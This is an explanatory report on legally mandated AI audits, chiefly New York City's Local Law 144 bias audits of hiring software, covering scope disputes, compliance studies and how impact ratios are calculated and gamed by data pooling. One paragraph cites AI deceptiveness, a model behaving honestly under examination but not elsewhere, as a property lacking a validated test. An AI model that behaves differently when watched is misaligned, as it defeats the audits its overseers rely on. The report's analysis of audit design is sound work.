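# What happens when law mandates audits of model properties that lack agreed definitions

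## How a law turns a word into an audit

An audit is a systematic check of an organization, product or process against existing criteria, usually by someone from outside. A familiar example is an audit of a company's accounts. In recent years lawmakers have also begun to order audits of artificial intelligence (AI). These cover software that ranks job applicants, the algorithms behind large online platforms and, since Illinois passed a law in July 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models. Lawmakers usually want to know whether a system has some feature that worries people, such as bias or the potential to cause a catastrophe. In this report, "property" means that feature, and "measure" means the calculation or test that stands in for it in an audit.

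Financial auditors work from accounting rules that already define what counts as revenue and when. AI auditors often have no equivalent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as an evaluation against predetermined criteria, and takes the question of what to test for as already answered in order to study how much access auditors need. For many properties, nobody has answered it. Legislators can still mandate the audit by naming the property in a statute without defining it, and someone else then has to turn that word into a procedure.

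### The parts of a mandate

Every audit mandate has to do the same things, in roughly this order. It names a property and specifies which firms and systems it covers. It sets a measure, and perhaps a passing threshold, or leaves these to someone else. Then it establishes who may do the audit, what the firm must publish, and the penalty for not complying.

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-documented example. The city council passed it in November 2021, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency in charge of the law, needed two drafts and two public hearings to write the detailed rule. It began enforcement on July 5, 2023.

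The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires audits for bias but never defines bias. The word appears only in the phrase "bias audit", which the law defines as an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor. The evaluation must at least test for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than another. The law covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. A program that only screens résumés at the first stage can qualify.

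The council named the kind of test but gave no formula. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) supplied one. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance after the employer has run the tool. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who advance, so it is 0.5 for the men and 0.4 for the women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group:

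impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

When a tool gives scores, auditors replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. They must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

American employment lawyers customarily judge such ratios by the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 guidelines that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies use. According to the EEOC (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths generally does not. The women's ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, a case the wording does not cover. If one fewer woman were selected, the ratio would be 0.78.

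This is only a rule of thumb. Under the same guidelines, a smaller gap can count if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. With 100 male and 100 female applicants and no real difference between the groups, chance alone would produce a gap of ten or more about one time in six. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 500 against 400 gives the same ratio of 0.8 but would almost never occur by chance.

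Local Law 144 sets no passing impact ratio, whether four-fifths or any other. An employer whose audit points to a disparate impact may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), DCWP's answers to common questions, explains that the law does not require any specific action in response to the results. A worked example in DCWP's rule covers a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. The sample includes only 12 Asian women, so the figure is shaky, but the example is a complete illustration of a bias audit.

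Parts of the audit requirement depend on federal rules that the EEOC is moving to withdraw. The EEOC plans to rescind its guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. DCWP wrote its own formula for the impact ratio, so the formula would survive. But the council defined the groups to compare as the categories that employers must report to the EEOC on a form called the EEO-1. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to abolish that form. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, reported in December that the commission had voted 2–1 to end the data collection. It is unclear what happens to the city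 law once the federal reporting duty it refers to is gone.

The auditor must be independent, meaning they had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool, do not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and have no financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors, and neither it nor the council set a professional qualification.

Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website a summary of an audit no more than a year old. The summary must include the number of applicants, the rates and the ratios for each group. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The council required this notice to let a candidate request an alternative selection process, but DCWP specified that its rule does not require the employer to provide one.

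The final step is the sanction. In New York, a first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, with every day of unlawful use counted as a separate violation. The violations are using a tool without an audit, failing to post the summary and failing to give notice. A bad ratio is not a violation, and few employers have posted any ratios. By comparison, Cen and Alur list a maximum penalty of 6% of worldwide annual turnover under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms.

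### Four ways to lack a definition

People who complain that a law leaves its key term undefined can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Sometimes the word is merely vague, as when a law covers a tool that "substantially assists" a decision but leaves unclear how much help that takes. One comment on DCWP's proposed rule, in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, raised the case of a score based 90% on a multiple-choice exam and 10% on a machine-learning tool. DCWP answered that a tool counts if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. On that reading, the 10% tool falls outside the law unless someone uses it to overrule the exam. A regulator can always fix this kind of vagueness by drawing a line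 that everybody can see, even if the line is a bad one.

Drawing a line helps much less when people dispute what the word means, as they do with "bias". The same comment objected that DCWP's proposal equated bias with a difference in scores between groups, whereas specialists in psychological testing also look at validity, meaning whether the scores measure what they are supposed to measure. A lifting test for warehouse work that passes far fewer women than men is biased if judged by its impact ratio. Someone who asks whether it correctly identifies the people able to do the lifting may conclude that it is not. The federal guidelines allow for both views by treating a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or meets certain other conditions. New York's mandatory calculations cover impact but not validation. DCWP was entitled to choose, but its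 choice settled only what employers must report, and a reader who holds the other view of bias learns little from the report.

A third difficulty arises when several exact definitions exist but conflict. For a tool that recommends candidates, three plausible definitions of fairness can conflict. The first requires that recommended candidates turn out suitable equally often in every group. The second requires that suitable candidates face the same risk of wrongful rejection whatever their group, and the third that unsuitable candidates have the same chance of being recommended. Where the groups differ in their share of suitable candidates, no tool can meet all three, apart from special cases such as a tool that never errs. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists disagreement among experts over such definitions as one of the obstacles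 to writing audit standards. Better drafting will not remove this conflict, so the most a drafter can do is choose openly which definition to give up.

Finally, people may agree well enough on what a word means and still have no validated test for it. Deceptiveness in AI models is an example. Under the EEOC's guidelines on hiring tests, an employer can validate a test by producing data showing that scores predict job performance, or by showing that the test's content is representative of the job or that it measures an identifiable trait that matters for the work. For deceptiveness, the equivalent would be evidence that a model which behaves honestly under examination will also behave honestly elsewhere, including when it could gain by lying. Researchers have built many tests of honesty in AI models, but none is backed by evidence that strong. A legislature can choose a threshold or settle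 a dispute over meaning by statute, but it cannot create a validated test that way.

### What the auditor signs

A company can also satisfy an audit mandate without anyone measuring the property. Suppose a rule requires a company to assess the risks of its hiring tool and put a named person in charge of them. An auditor can check both and report that the company complied, whatever the tool does to applicants. Unlike an audit that computes impact ratios, this one evaluates the company's conduct rather than the tool.

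Real audits mix the two. Lam and colleagues, whose firm BABL AI performs audits under Local Law 144, drew up a list of criteria for them. Some criteria cover the calculation. The audited company must define the data set, the groups and what counts as a positive outcome, and must disclose the impact ratios. The rest cover governance and risk assessment, neither of which the law mentions. Lam and colleagues included them because they doubt that a company's figures can be trusted if nobody there is responsible for the risk. Their framework ends in a certificate that the system has passed or failed, but the criterion on impact ratios requires only disclosure, so a tool with very poor ratios could pass that part.

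Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the firm runs the tests and the auditor examines its evidence. They built their criteria for indirect verification, partly because it is cheaper at scale and partly because auditors who run the tests may be too close to them to judge them impartially. They concede that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

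The auditor needs audit criteria, which are written standards for judging the findings. Lam and colleagues describe these as conditions that an auditor can verify and that allow an unambiguous opinion on whether the firm has met each one. Under ISAE 3000, the accountancy profession's general standard for assurance work on anything other than past financial information, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliability is the hardest of these to achieve when a definition is missing, because it requires that different auditors working in similar circumstances reach much the same result.

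Financial auditors also state how sure they are. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022), an edition of ISAE 3000, defines two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance means that the auditor has cut the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. Limited assurance involves less work and leaves a higher risk, but it must still add something to the reader's confidence. The ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* explains how the wording differs. With reasonable assurance, the auditor makes a positive statement, for example that the employer calculated its impact ratios correctly. With limited assurance, the auditor makes a negative one, that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the employer got them wrong. No auditor can give absolute assurance, because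 the risk of a wrong conclusion never falls to zero.

Both levels of assurance describe how strong the evidence for a conclusion is, and neither can make up for a missing definition. The auditor looks for material misstatements, and in ISAE 3000 a misstatement is a difference between what the firm reported and what a proper measurement *under the criteria* would have given. Without criteria, no report can be misstated, and the levels of assurance have no meaning. An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a ratio is 0.8, but can't do the same for the claim that a tool is "unbiased" until someone has decided what would make that claim false.

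While the rule was still in draft, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told DCWP in a comment included in New York City's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools Updated* that the city had defined the impact ratio but not the procedures that would show whether an auditor had done the job adequately. The final rule contains worked tables but no such procedures, and it does not specify a level of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot obtain assurance must decline to give a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw if a qualified conclusion would not be enough. New York does not require its bias auditors to follow that or any other professional standard. An employer still needs an audit to keep using its tool, but if one auditor withdraws, it can hire another.

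## Deciding who must be audited

An employer needs an auditor only if Local Law 144 covers its software, and the employer decides whether it does. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision. Few employers have posted an audit, and because coverage depends on how each firm uses its software, outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

### One tool, two sets of duties

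Under DCWP's reading of "substantially assist or replace", the law covers a tool only if a firm relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule another conclusion. A firm that lets software reject half its applicants before anyone reads their applications is relying solely on the output for those rejections, even if people interview the rest. A firm uses a score to overrule a manager if its policy excludes anyone who scores below 60 and the manager wants to hire such a candidate.

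The condition about weight can oddly require an audit of one employer but not of another whose applicants are affected far more by the same tool's score. Suppose the first employer gives the score 20% of the weight in its decisions and spreads the other 80% equally over eight other criteria. The score outweighs each of the others, which get 10% each, so the employer needs an audit. The second employer gives the score 50% and an interview 50%. The score does not outweigh the interview, so this employer needs no audit unless it also uses the score to overrule people.

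Those two employers have written down their weights, but a recruiter who reads a score, a résumé and interview notes before deciding has none to show. Whether the score counted for more than the interview depends on how she reasoned, and she may not know that herself.

The duty to audit therefore depends on how an employer uses the software, not on the software itself. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, point out that a job seeker could encounter the same vendor's tool at two firms and be protected by an audit at only one. Tools that made hiring decisions entirely by themselves would clearly be covered, but Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, a study based on interviews with 17 auditors and other practitioners, knew of no product on the market that fully replaces human judgement. In practice, then, whether a tool must be audited depends almost entirely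 on how the word "assist" is interpreted.

The law also covers software only if it makes a prediction or a classification and a computer at least partly identified the inputs and how much each one counts. A points formula whose weights a manager chose by hand is exempt, even if it decides every application. Groves and colleagues note that this holds even for weights chosen in order to discriminate. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position or whom the employer is considering for promotion, so it doesn't cover software that decides who sees a job advertisement.

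### The fight over the wording

DCWP's first draft, from September 2022, was slightly wider. It covered outputs that an employer used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, according to the National Law Review's *NYC Issues Proposed Rules for Its Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*. In December DCWP deleted "or modify". A score that moves a candidate from third place to first, without reversing anyone's decision, might have counted under the September draft but probably does not now.

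The change drew objections from both sides. Groves and colleagues, some of whom had submitted comments themselves, reviewed the 46 comments on the December draft. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, which often asked DCWP to drop the "substantially assist" criterion because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Vendors and hiring platforms mostly thought the law was too broad, and industry commenters wanted to keep the criterion.

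In the letters DCWP published as *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce wanted the rule to apply only when an employer relies solely on a tool's output, and to exempt software that searches résumés for skills or experience. ADP, which sells payroll and hiring software, had praised the first draft for not covering supplementary uses of machine learning. On the other side, Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, predicted that employers would describe every use of an algorithm as one part of a holistic assessment in which no factor outweighs the others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, expected employers to call the outputs "recommendations" and let staff rubber-stamp them. It proposed covering any tool whose output is an important or significant factor in the decision.

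The auditing firm BABL AI gave the most detailed prediction, telling DCWP that employers very rarely deploy a tool in any of the three ways. Typically, a recruiter sees a score alongside the candidate's profile and other assessment results, all on one screen or a click away. The employer can then say that the score was not the only factor, was not the main one and was not used to overrule anybody. BABL AI sells audits, so it had as much reason to want a wide law as ADP had to want a narrow one, but anyone who has used these products can check its description of what recruiters see.

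DCWP kept the December wording on "substantially assist" but widened its definition of machine learning. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, had read even the looser September draft to mean that a tool was probably not covered unless its output was the only factor or the most significant one.

Broader wording would have covered more employers, but outsiders still could not have told which ones, because they cannot see whether a score was "an important factor" any more than whether it was the weightiest. Wright and colleagues would instead require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Anyone who learned that a firm used such a system would then know that the firm owed an audit. However, some firms would pay for audits of scores that they barely look at. DCWP probably could not have made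 this change by itself, because the council had written the condition about use into the law.

### What 155 students could find

A few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues made the fullest early attempt to find out who had complied. They recruited 155 students from a large lecture course at Cornell University and trained them for an hour to look for audit reports and candidate notices as a job seeker would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students recorded anything that might count as a report or notice, and the researchers then removed the items that did not qualify. Because the students did not apply for jobs, they could not see notices that an employer supplies only after someone applies.

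They found very little:

| Employers | Number searched | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Students often gave up after clicking through pages of privacy policies, diversity statements and pay reports. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use such tools, or did not rely on them alone. A company that does not rely on a tool alone may still be covered, because the law also applies to a tool that counts more than any other factor.

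Wright and colleagues drew their sample at random from a list of 511 employers, most of which had either recently hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the country's top internship providers. These firms tend to offer professional jobs, so the results may not carry over to, say, warehouses or restaurants. The list also included employers that the researchers already knew from a pilot search for audits, which raises the share with an audit, while the half-hour limit lowers it.

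To find out what they had missed, the researchers then sent the employers 387 follow-up e-mails and got 26 completed surveys. In 23 of these, the employer said that the law did not apply to it. Two other employers supplied an audit that the researchers had not seen, and one said that it used such tools elsewhere but avoided using them for New York jobs in order to comply. BABL AI had led DCWP to expect the answer that the 23 employers gave. But the respondents were a small, self-selected group, and a firm with no hiring software at all could also truthfully say that the law did not apply to it.

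### Null compliance

A searcher who finds no audit cannot call that a breach without knowing whether the employer had to have one. Wright and colleagues call this state of public knowledge "null compliance" and warn against reading these figures as a compliance rate of 5%.

They list seven things that might lie behind an empty search. Some are lawful and some are not, as becomes clear when one applies DCWP's rule to each:

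| What might be going on | Is the employer in breach? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool passes the scope test |
| It uses one but has concluded that the law does not cover it | Only if that conclusion is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for or waiting on an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
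| It has an audit but keeps the results back to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It has an audit and sends candidates their notice by e-mail or post | Not over the notice, but the audit summary must still be on its website |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rule demands a clear and conspicuous place |

The rate of non-compliance is the number of covered employers that failed to post a report, divided by the total number of covered employers, which nobody knows. Of the 267 employers with jobs in New York, 14 posted a report. If the law covered only those 14, the rate is zero. If it covered all 267, then 253 failed to post and the rate is about 95%. The students' findings are consistent with any rate in that range, and a larger team of students would not have narrowed it. That would take an investigation by DCWP, or someone with access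 to the firms who could see how they make their decisions.

Even the 14 reports do not prove that the law covered 14 employers. Some firms publish audits that the law may not require of them, out of caution or to protect their reputation. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer, in which it explained that it did not consider the tool an AEDT. If the law did not apply to that employer, counting it as compliant is also a mistake.

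Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues faced the same difficulty in a later, more thorough search. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), they spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months collecting every audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports from 31 organisations, a few of them vendors that had posted audits of their own products. The reports contained 116 separate audits, since one report can cover several tools or several kinds of job.

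They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, or roughly ten firms. According to an industry report they cite, more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software. This software often includes automated scoring, but a company that leaves the scores switched off or gives them little weight has nothing to audit, so the gap between the two figures does not measure evasion.

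Audits are due every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 organisations may have let their audits lapse, dropped the tool, or decided that it was never covered. Some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared from its website before the researchers had saved a proper copy, so they had to leave it out of their data.

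### Whether employers hide bad results

Of the seven explanations, the most damaging to the law would be that employers get audits and don't publish the results they dislike. The public would then see mainly favorable audits and conclude that hiring software is fairer than it is.

The published numbers gave Wright and colleagues some reason to suspect this. Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 reports included only 13 different ones. These contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. (The paper gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, but 377 out of 386 is nearly 98%.) Auditors had told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. More than one auditor also said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool within the law's scope and then declined to post the audit.

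One documented case might be an example. An employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and took it down before the study began. It did not reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it, and they acknowledge that it may have stopped using the tool in New York. That would not fully justify the removal, because DCWP requires the summary to stay up for at least six months after the tool's last use, and the students started searching less than four months after enforcement began. An employer that had used a covered tool at any point since then should still have had the summary on its site. If the tool was never covered, the employer had posted the report voluntarily and could remove it at any time.

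Employers have a motive to avoid publishing an audit. A ratio below 0.8 on a company's own website would help anyone suing it for discrimination, and neither the city nor the federal government offers a safe harbour, meaning a promise that a published audit will not be used against the firm. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not publishing at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and argue that a discrimination case can cost much more. However, the one settlement over hiring software that they cite was for less than that maximum, with iTutorGroup paying the EEOC $365,000 in 2023. Employers will also consider how likely they are to be fined or sued, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no case in which DCWP had enforced the law. The EEOC's retreat from its own guidelines may since have reduced the federal threat, though rejected applicants can still sue.

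The risk of being sued would lead a cautious lawyer to hold back good results too. A ratio above 0.8 does not rule out a lawsuit, and a table of selection rates by race can help a plaintiff whatever the rates are. So this risk can explain why there are so few audits, but not why the published ones look good.

The good ratios also have more innocent explanations. Everyone in the industry knows about the four-fifths rule, and vendors have every reason to adjust their products until they pass it. DCWP also lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and a fifth of the ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues examined were missing for this reason. Chance can produce a very low ratio in a small group, so these omissions remove many of the ratios most likely to fail. The groups left out were usually Native American and Pacific Islander applicants,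 so the reports contain the least information about them. Wright and colleagues say their data are consistent with selective publication but cannot prove it.

Gerchick and colleagues then reported what sounds like the opposite result. In their collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the contrast comes from counting different things. Wright and colleagues counted single ratios. Gerchick and colleagues counted whole audits, and one low ratio is enough to put an audit among the 53%. The model audit in DCWP's rule contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and fourteen for combinations. Suppose that each of the 23 had the same chance of falling below 0.8 as the ratios in the earlier study, 9 in 386, and that they were independent of each other. The share of audits with at least one low ratio would then be

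1 − (1 − 9/386)^23 ≈ 0.42

Real ratios are not independent. A tool that scores one group badly tends to produce several low ratios at once, which would lower the 42%. Even so, the same documents could have a rate of about 2% when counted by ratio and around 40% when counted by audit. Gerchick and colleagues' own data show that the rate depends on the unit counted. When they treated the results by sex, by race and so on as separate sets, only 23% of the sets had a low ratio.

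The samples also differ. The earlier figure is based on 13 reports, so two or three bad ones would have changed it a lot. The later figure covers an additional year and includes audits that vendors chose to publish, presumably as advertising.

The 53% figure makes it hard to believe that employers routinely withhold audits with bad numbers, since many such audits are online. It is also roughly what one would expect if the auditors were right about the tools and no employer was hiding anything, although the posted audits have errors and gaps. The evidence for selective publication is therefore mostly what auditors said about their clients. Auditors are in a position to know, and they have little to gain from admitting that their reports go unread. But they did not say how many clients they meant, and nobody can count the unpublished audits because employers do not have to file them with DCWP.

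## Turning "bias" into a number

Two auditors who both follow DCWP's formula for the impact ratio can publish different ratios for the same tool, because each has to decide whose applications to count, which outcome to treat as success and which group to compare the others with. Even a correctly calculated ratio may have little to do with who gets hired.

### From applications to a ratio

DCWP's final rule includes a worked example about a tool that screens résumés. A vendor hands an independent auditor its records of applicants to several employers. Of 797 white applicants, 412 advanced, the highest rate of any racial group. Of 390 Black applicants, 170 advanced. The impact ratio for Black applicants is therefore

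(170 / 390) / (412 / 797) = 0.436 / 0.517 = 0.84

The auditor calculates the other 22 ratios in the same way.

Even this official example contains an error. In the table by race, 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants advanced, which gives a ratio of 0.97. In the table of combinations, Hispanic men and women add up to 172 out of 395, which would give 0.84. The two tables agree for every other group. The mismatch was already in DCWP's December draft and remained after a round of public comments.

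The choice of records matters more than the arithmetic. Auditors must normally use historical data, records of the tool's actual use, but DCWP set no limits on where or when those records were made. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspect from the population figures in some published audits that the data came from outside New York. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells bias audits, and would restrict auditors to data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

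An employer may also rely on records pooled from several employers, as long as it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Suppose one employer's tool advances 50 of 100 men but only 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.40. Other employers using the same tool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled records show 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women advancing, so the first employer can lawfully post a ratio of 0.94.

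Pooling data across jobs can have the same effect. Parity, an auditing firm, warned DCWP that a tool could treat nurses fairly, discriminate among engineers, and still pass the four-fifths rule if the auditor combined the two groups. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits they collected, and often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a video-interviewing company, seem to include some of the same results.

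If an employer has too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, it may use test data, which DCWP defines as any data that is not historical. This condition is hard to apply because statistical significance describes a result, not a data set. An audit of a tool that treats everyone alike would usually find no significant gap, however many records it covered. In its examples, DCWP treats six months of one agency's records as too little and three years of one employer's as enough, but it doesn't give a number of applicants.

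Of the reports Gerchick and colleagues found, about 16% used test data, 75% used historical data, and the rest were unclear. In some of the test data, the applicants' scores were random numbers from a standard programming function. Random scores give every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so with enough made-up applicants the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. DCWP requires employers to describe how they obtained their test data, but not to show that it resembles data from real applicants.

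The outcome also needs interpreting. Under DCWP's definition, a group's selection rate can count people who moved forward after the employer used the tool, so it may also reflect a recruiter's decisions. Parity pointed out that a manager who cares a lot about diversity could offset a discriminatory algorithm's effect on these figures, or the reverse. For a few tools, a high rate is bad for the group. HackerRank, which sells coding tests, commissioned audits of a plagiarism detector, which flags candidates for suspected plagiarism. Gerchick and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of ratios.

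Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the résumé example, only one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8, the 0.789 for Native American women, of whom 7 out of 17 advanced. They are 0.7% of the sample, so an auditor could drop their ratio, and none of the rest would fail the four-fifths rule. There is a decent statistical reason to drop it, since one more success would have raised it to 0.90. An auditor who omits a ratio must still publish the group's size and rate and give a reason, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves. But Native American and Pacific Islander residents each make up far less than 2% of New York's population, so auditors with representative data could omit their ratios every year. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the 2% exception removed.

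### Ratios that should not exist

DCWP's definition puts the highest rate in the denominator, so no ratio can exceed 1. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Most of these were DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue tools for the four employers named above. DCI combined data in a way that sometimes put a group other than the most selected one in the denominator. The 54% is therefore mainly evidence about one auditor's method, not about how auditors in general read the rule.

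Another audit had apparently ignored groups below 2% when choosing the comparison group, then reported a ratio for one of them anyway. The literal definition can produce strange results here. Suppose that half of the white applicants and 45% of the Black applicants advance, along with 12 of the 15 Pacific Islanders. The 15 Pacific Islanders have the highest rate, 80%, so they set the denominator:

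| Group | Selection rate | Ratio, all groups counted | Ratio, small group ignored as comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander | 80% | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| White | 50% | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Black | 45% | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Including or excluding a group of fifteen people determines whether the tool seems to fail almost everyone or nobody. DCWP lets auditors exclude small groups from the "required calculations" for the impact ratio, but it is unclear whether those calculations include choosing the ratio's denominator.

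Comparing selection rates by dividing one by the other is itself a choice. Fred Oswald of Rice University told DCWP that rates of 1.5% and 2% violate the four-fifths rule despite being only half a percentage point apart, while rates of 76% and 95% do not, despite being 19 points apart. In the second case, the rejection rates are 24% and 5%, so one group is rejected nearly five times as often as the other.

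### From averages to the median

Many tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide what to do with it. DCWP first proposed a different formula for these tools. Its September draft, *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), would have had auditors divide each group's average score by that of the highest-scoring group.

The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, objected that this ignores how widely scores vary. Its comment, published by the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, described three tools that each give one group an average of 50 and another an average of 44, a ratio of 0.88. The tools differ only in the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. The 6-point gap is small if the standard deviation is 24 points, but large if it is 6.

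The ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor adds 100 points to everybody's score, the averages become 150 and 144 and the ratio rises to 0.96, although the applicants' ranking hasn't changed. Holistic AI, another auditing firm, added that an average means little when a few scores are extreme or when scores cluster around two separate values.

The Institute suggested a common statistic in psychology, the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. In its December draft, DCWP instead switched to the measure now in force, the share of each group that scores above the median. The only reason it gave was that commenters had raised various issues.

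The new measure does fix the problems above. It depends only on the order of the applicants, so adding 100 points changes nothing and a few extreme scores hardly matter. It also separates the Institute's three tools. The last column below assumes that the two groups are equally large and that their scores follow bell curves:

| Standard deviation | Ratio of averages | The Institute's statistic | Ratio of shares above the median |
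|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Under the September draft, all three tools would have cleared the four-fifths rule comfortably. Under the final rule, two of them fall below it.

### What happens above the median

Employers rarely hire the top half of their applicants. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, told DCWP that in one year it received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions, or about 29 per position. An early screen would let through more than one in 29 applicants, but an employer with that many applications has little reason to set its cut-off at the median.

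Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that both of DCWP's measures miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They wrote the paper at Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors under the law. A small example shows the problem. Twenty people apply, ten from each of two groups, and a tool gives them these scores:

- Group A: 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 30, 28, 26, 24, 22
- Group B: 70, 68, 66, 64, 62, 50, 48, 46, 44, 42

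Both groups have an average of 56. The median of all twenty scores is also 56, and five people in each group score above it. Both the September formula and the final one therefore give a ratio of exactly 1. The result is very different at other cut-offs:

| Employer accepts scores above | Group A | Group B | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0.50 |
| 56 (the median) | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 1.00 |
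| 80 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |

An employer with a cut-off of 80 would hire nobody from group B and could still publish a perfect audit result. A cut-off of 40 would instead put group A at a disadvantage.

These scores are contrived, but ordinary ones can also mislead, though less severely. The Institute's first tool, with bell-shaped scores, has a ratio of 0.82 at the median. If an employer accepts only the top 5% of applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.60. The gap between the groups has not changed, but a small shift in a bell curve makes a much bigger proportional difference near its end than in its middle.

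Filippi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which scores are fair only if the same share of each group clears every possible cut-off. The median measure tests only one cut-off. In one of their simulated cases, the lower halves of two groups have the same distribution, while the upper halves center on 70 for one group and 80 for the other. The average and median measures are both near 1, and the disadvantage appears only when the cut-off is above the middle of the distribution.

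They also examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that passed everyone who scored above 50 out of 100. The company had trained ten models, and each was tested by gender and by ethnicity, for 20 comparisons in total. In 16 of them, the median and the company's actual cut-off gave the same result under the four-fifths rule for every group. In three, a group had a ratio of at least 0.8 at the median but fell below 0.8 at the actual cut-off. With one model, for instance, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off. In the remaining comparison, Asian candidates had a ratio below 0.8 at the median but 0.91 at the cut-off.

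This is weaker evidence than the simulated cases might suggest. One of the three missed gaps was a difference between 0.800 and 0.786, which hardly matters. But the company's cut-off was in the middle of its scale, where Filippi and colleagues had expected the two measures to agree, so an employer with a stricter cut-off could well find more disagreement.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. The first is the average of the impact ratio over every possible pass rate, and the second is the share of pass rates at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities just mentioned, the average is 0.83 and the share is 0.65. They use a threshold of 0.8 for both measures, so the tool passes on the average but fails on the share. They don't claim that either measure will always detect bias, and they recommend publishing several. If an employer has a fixed cut-off,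 they think the auditor should use that instead.

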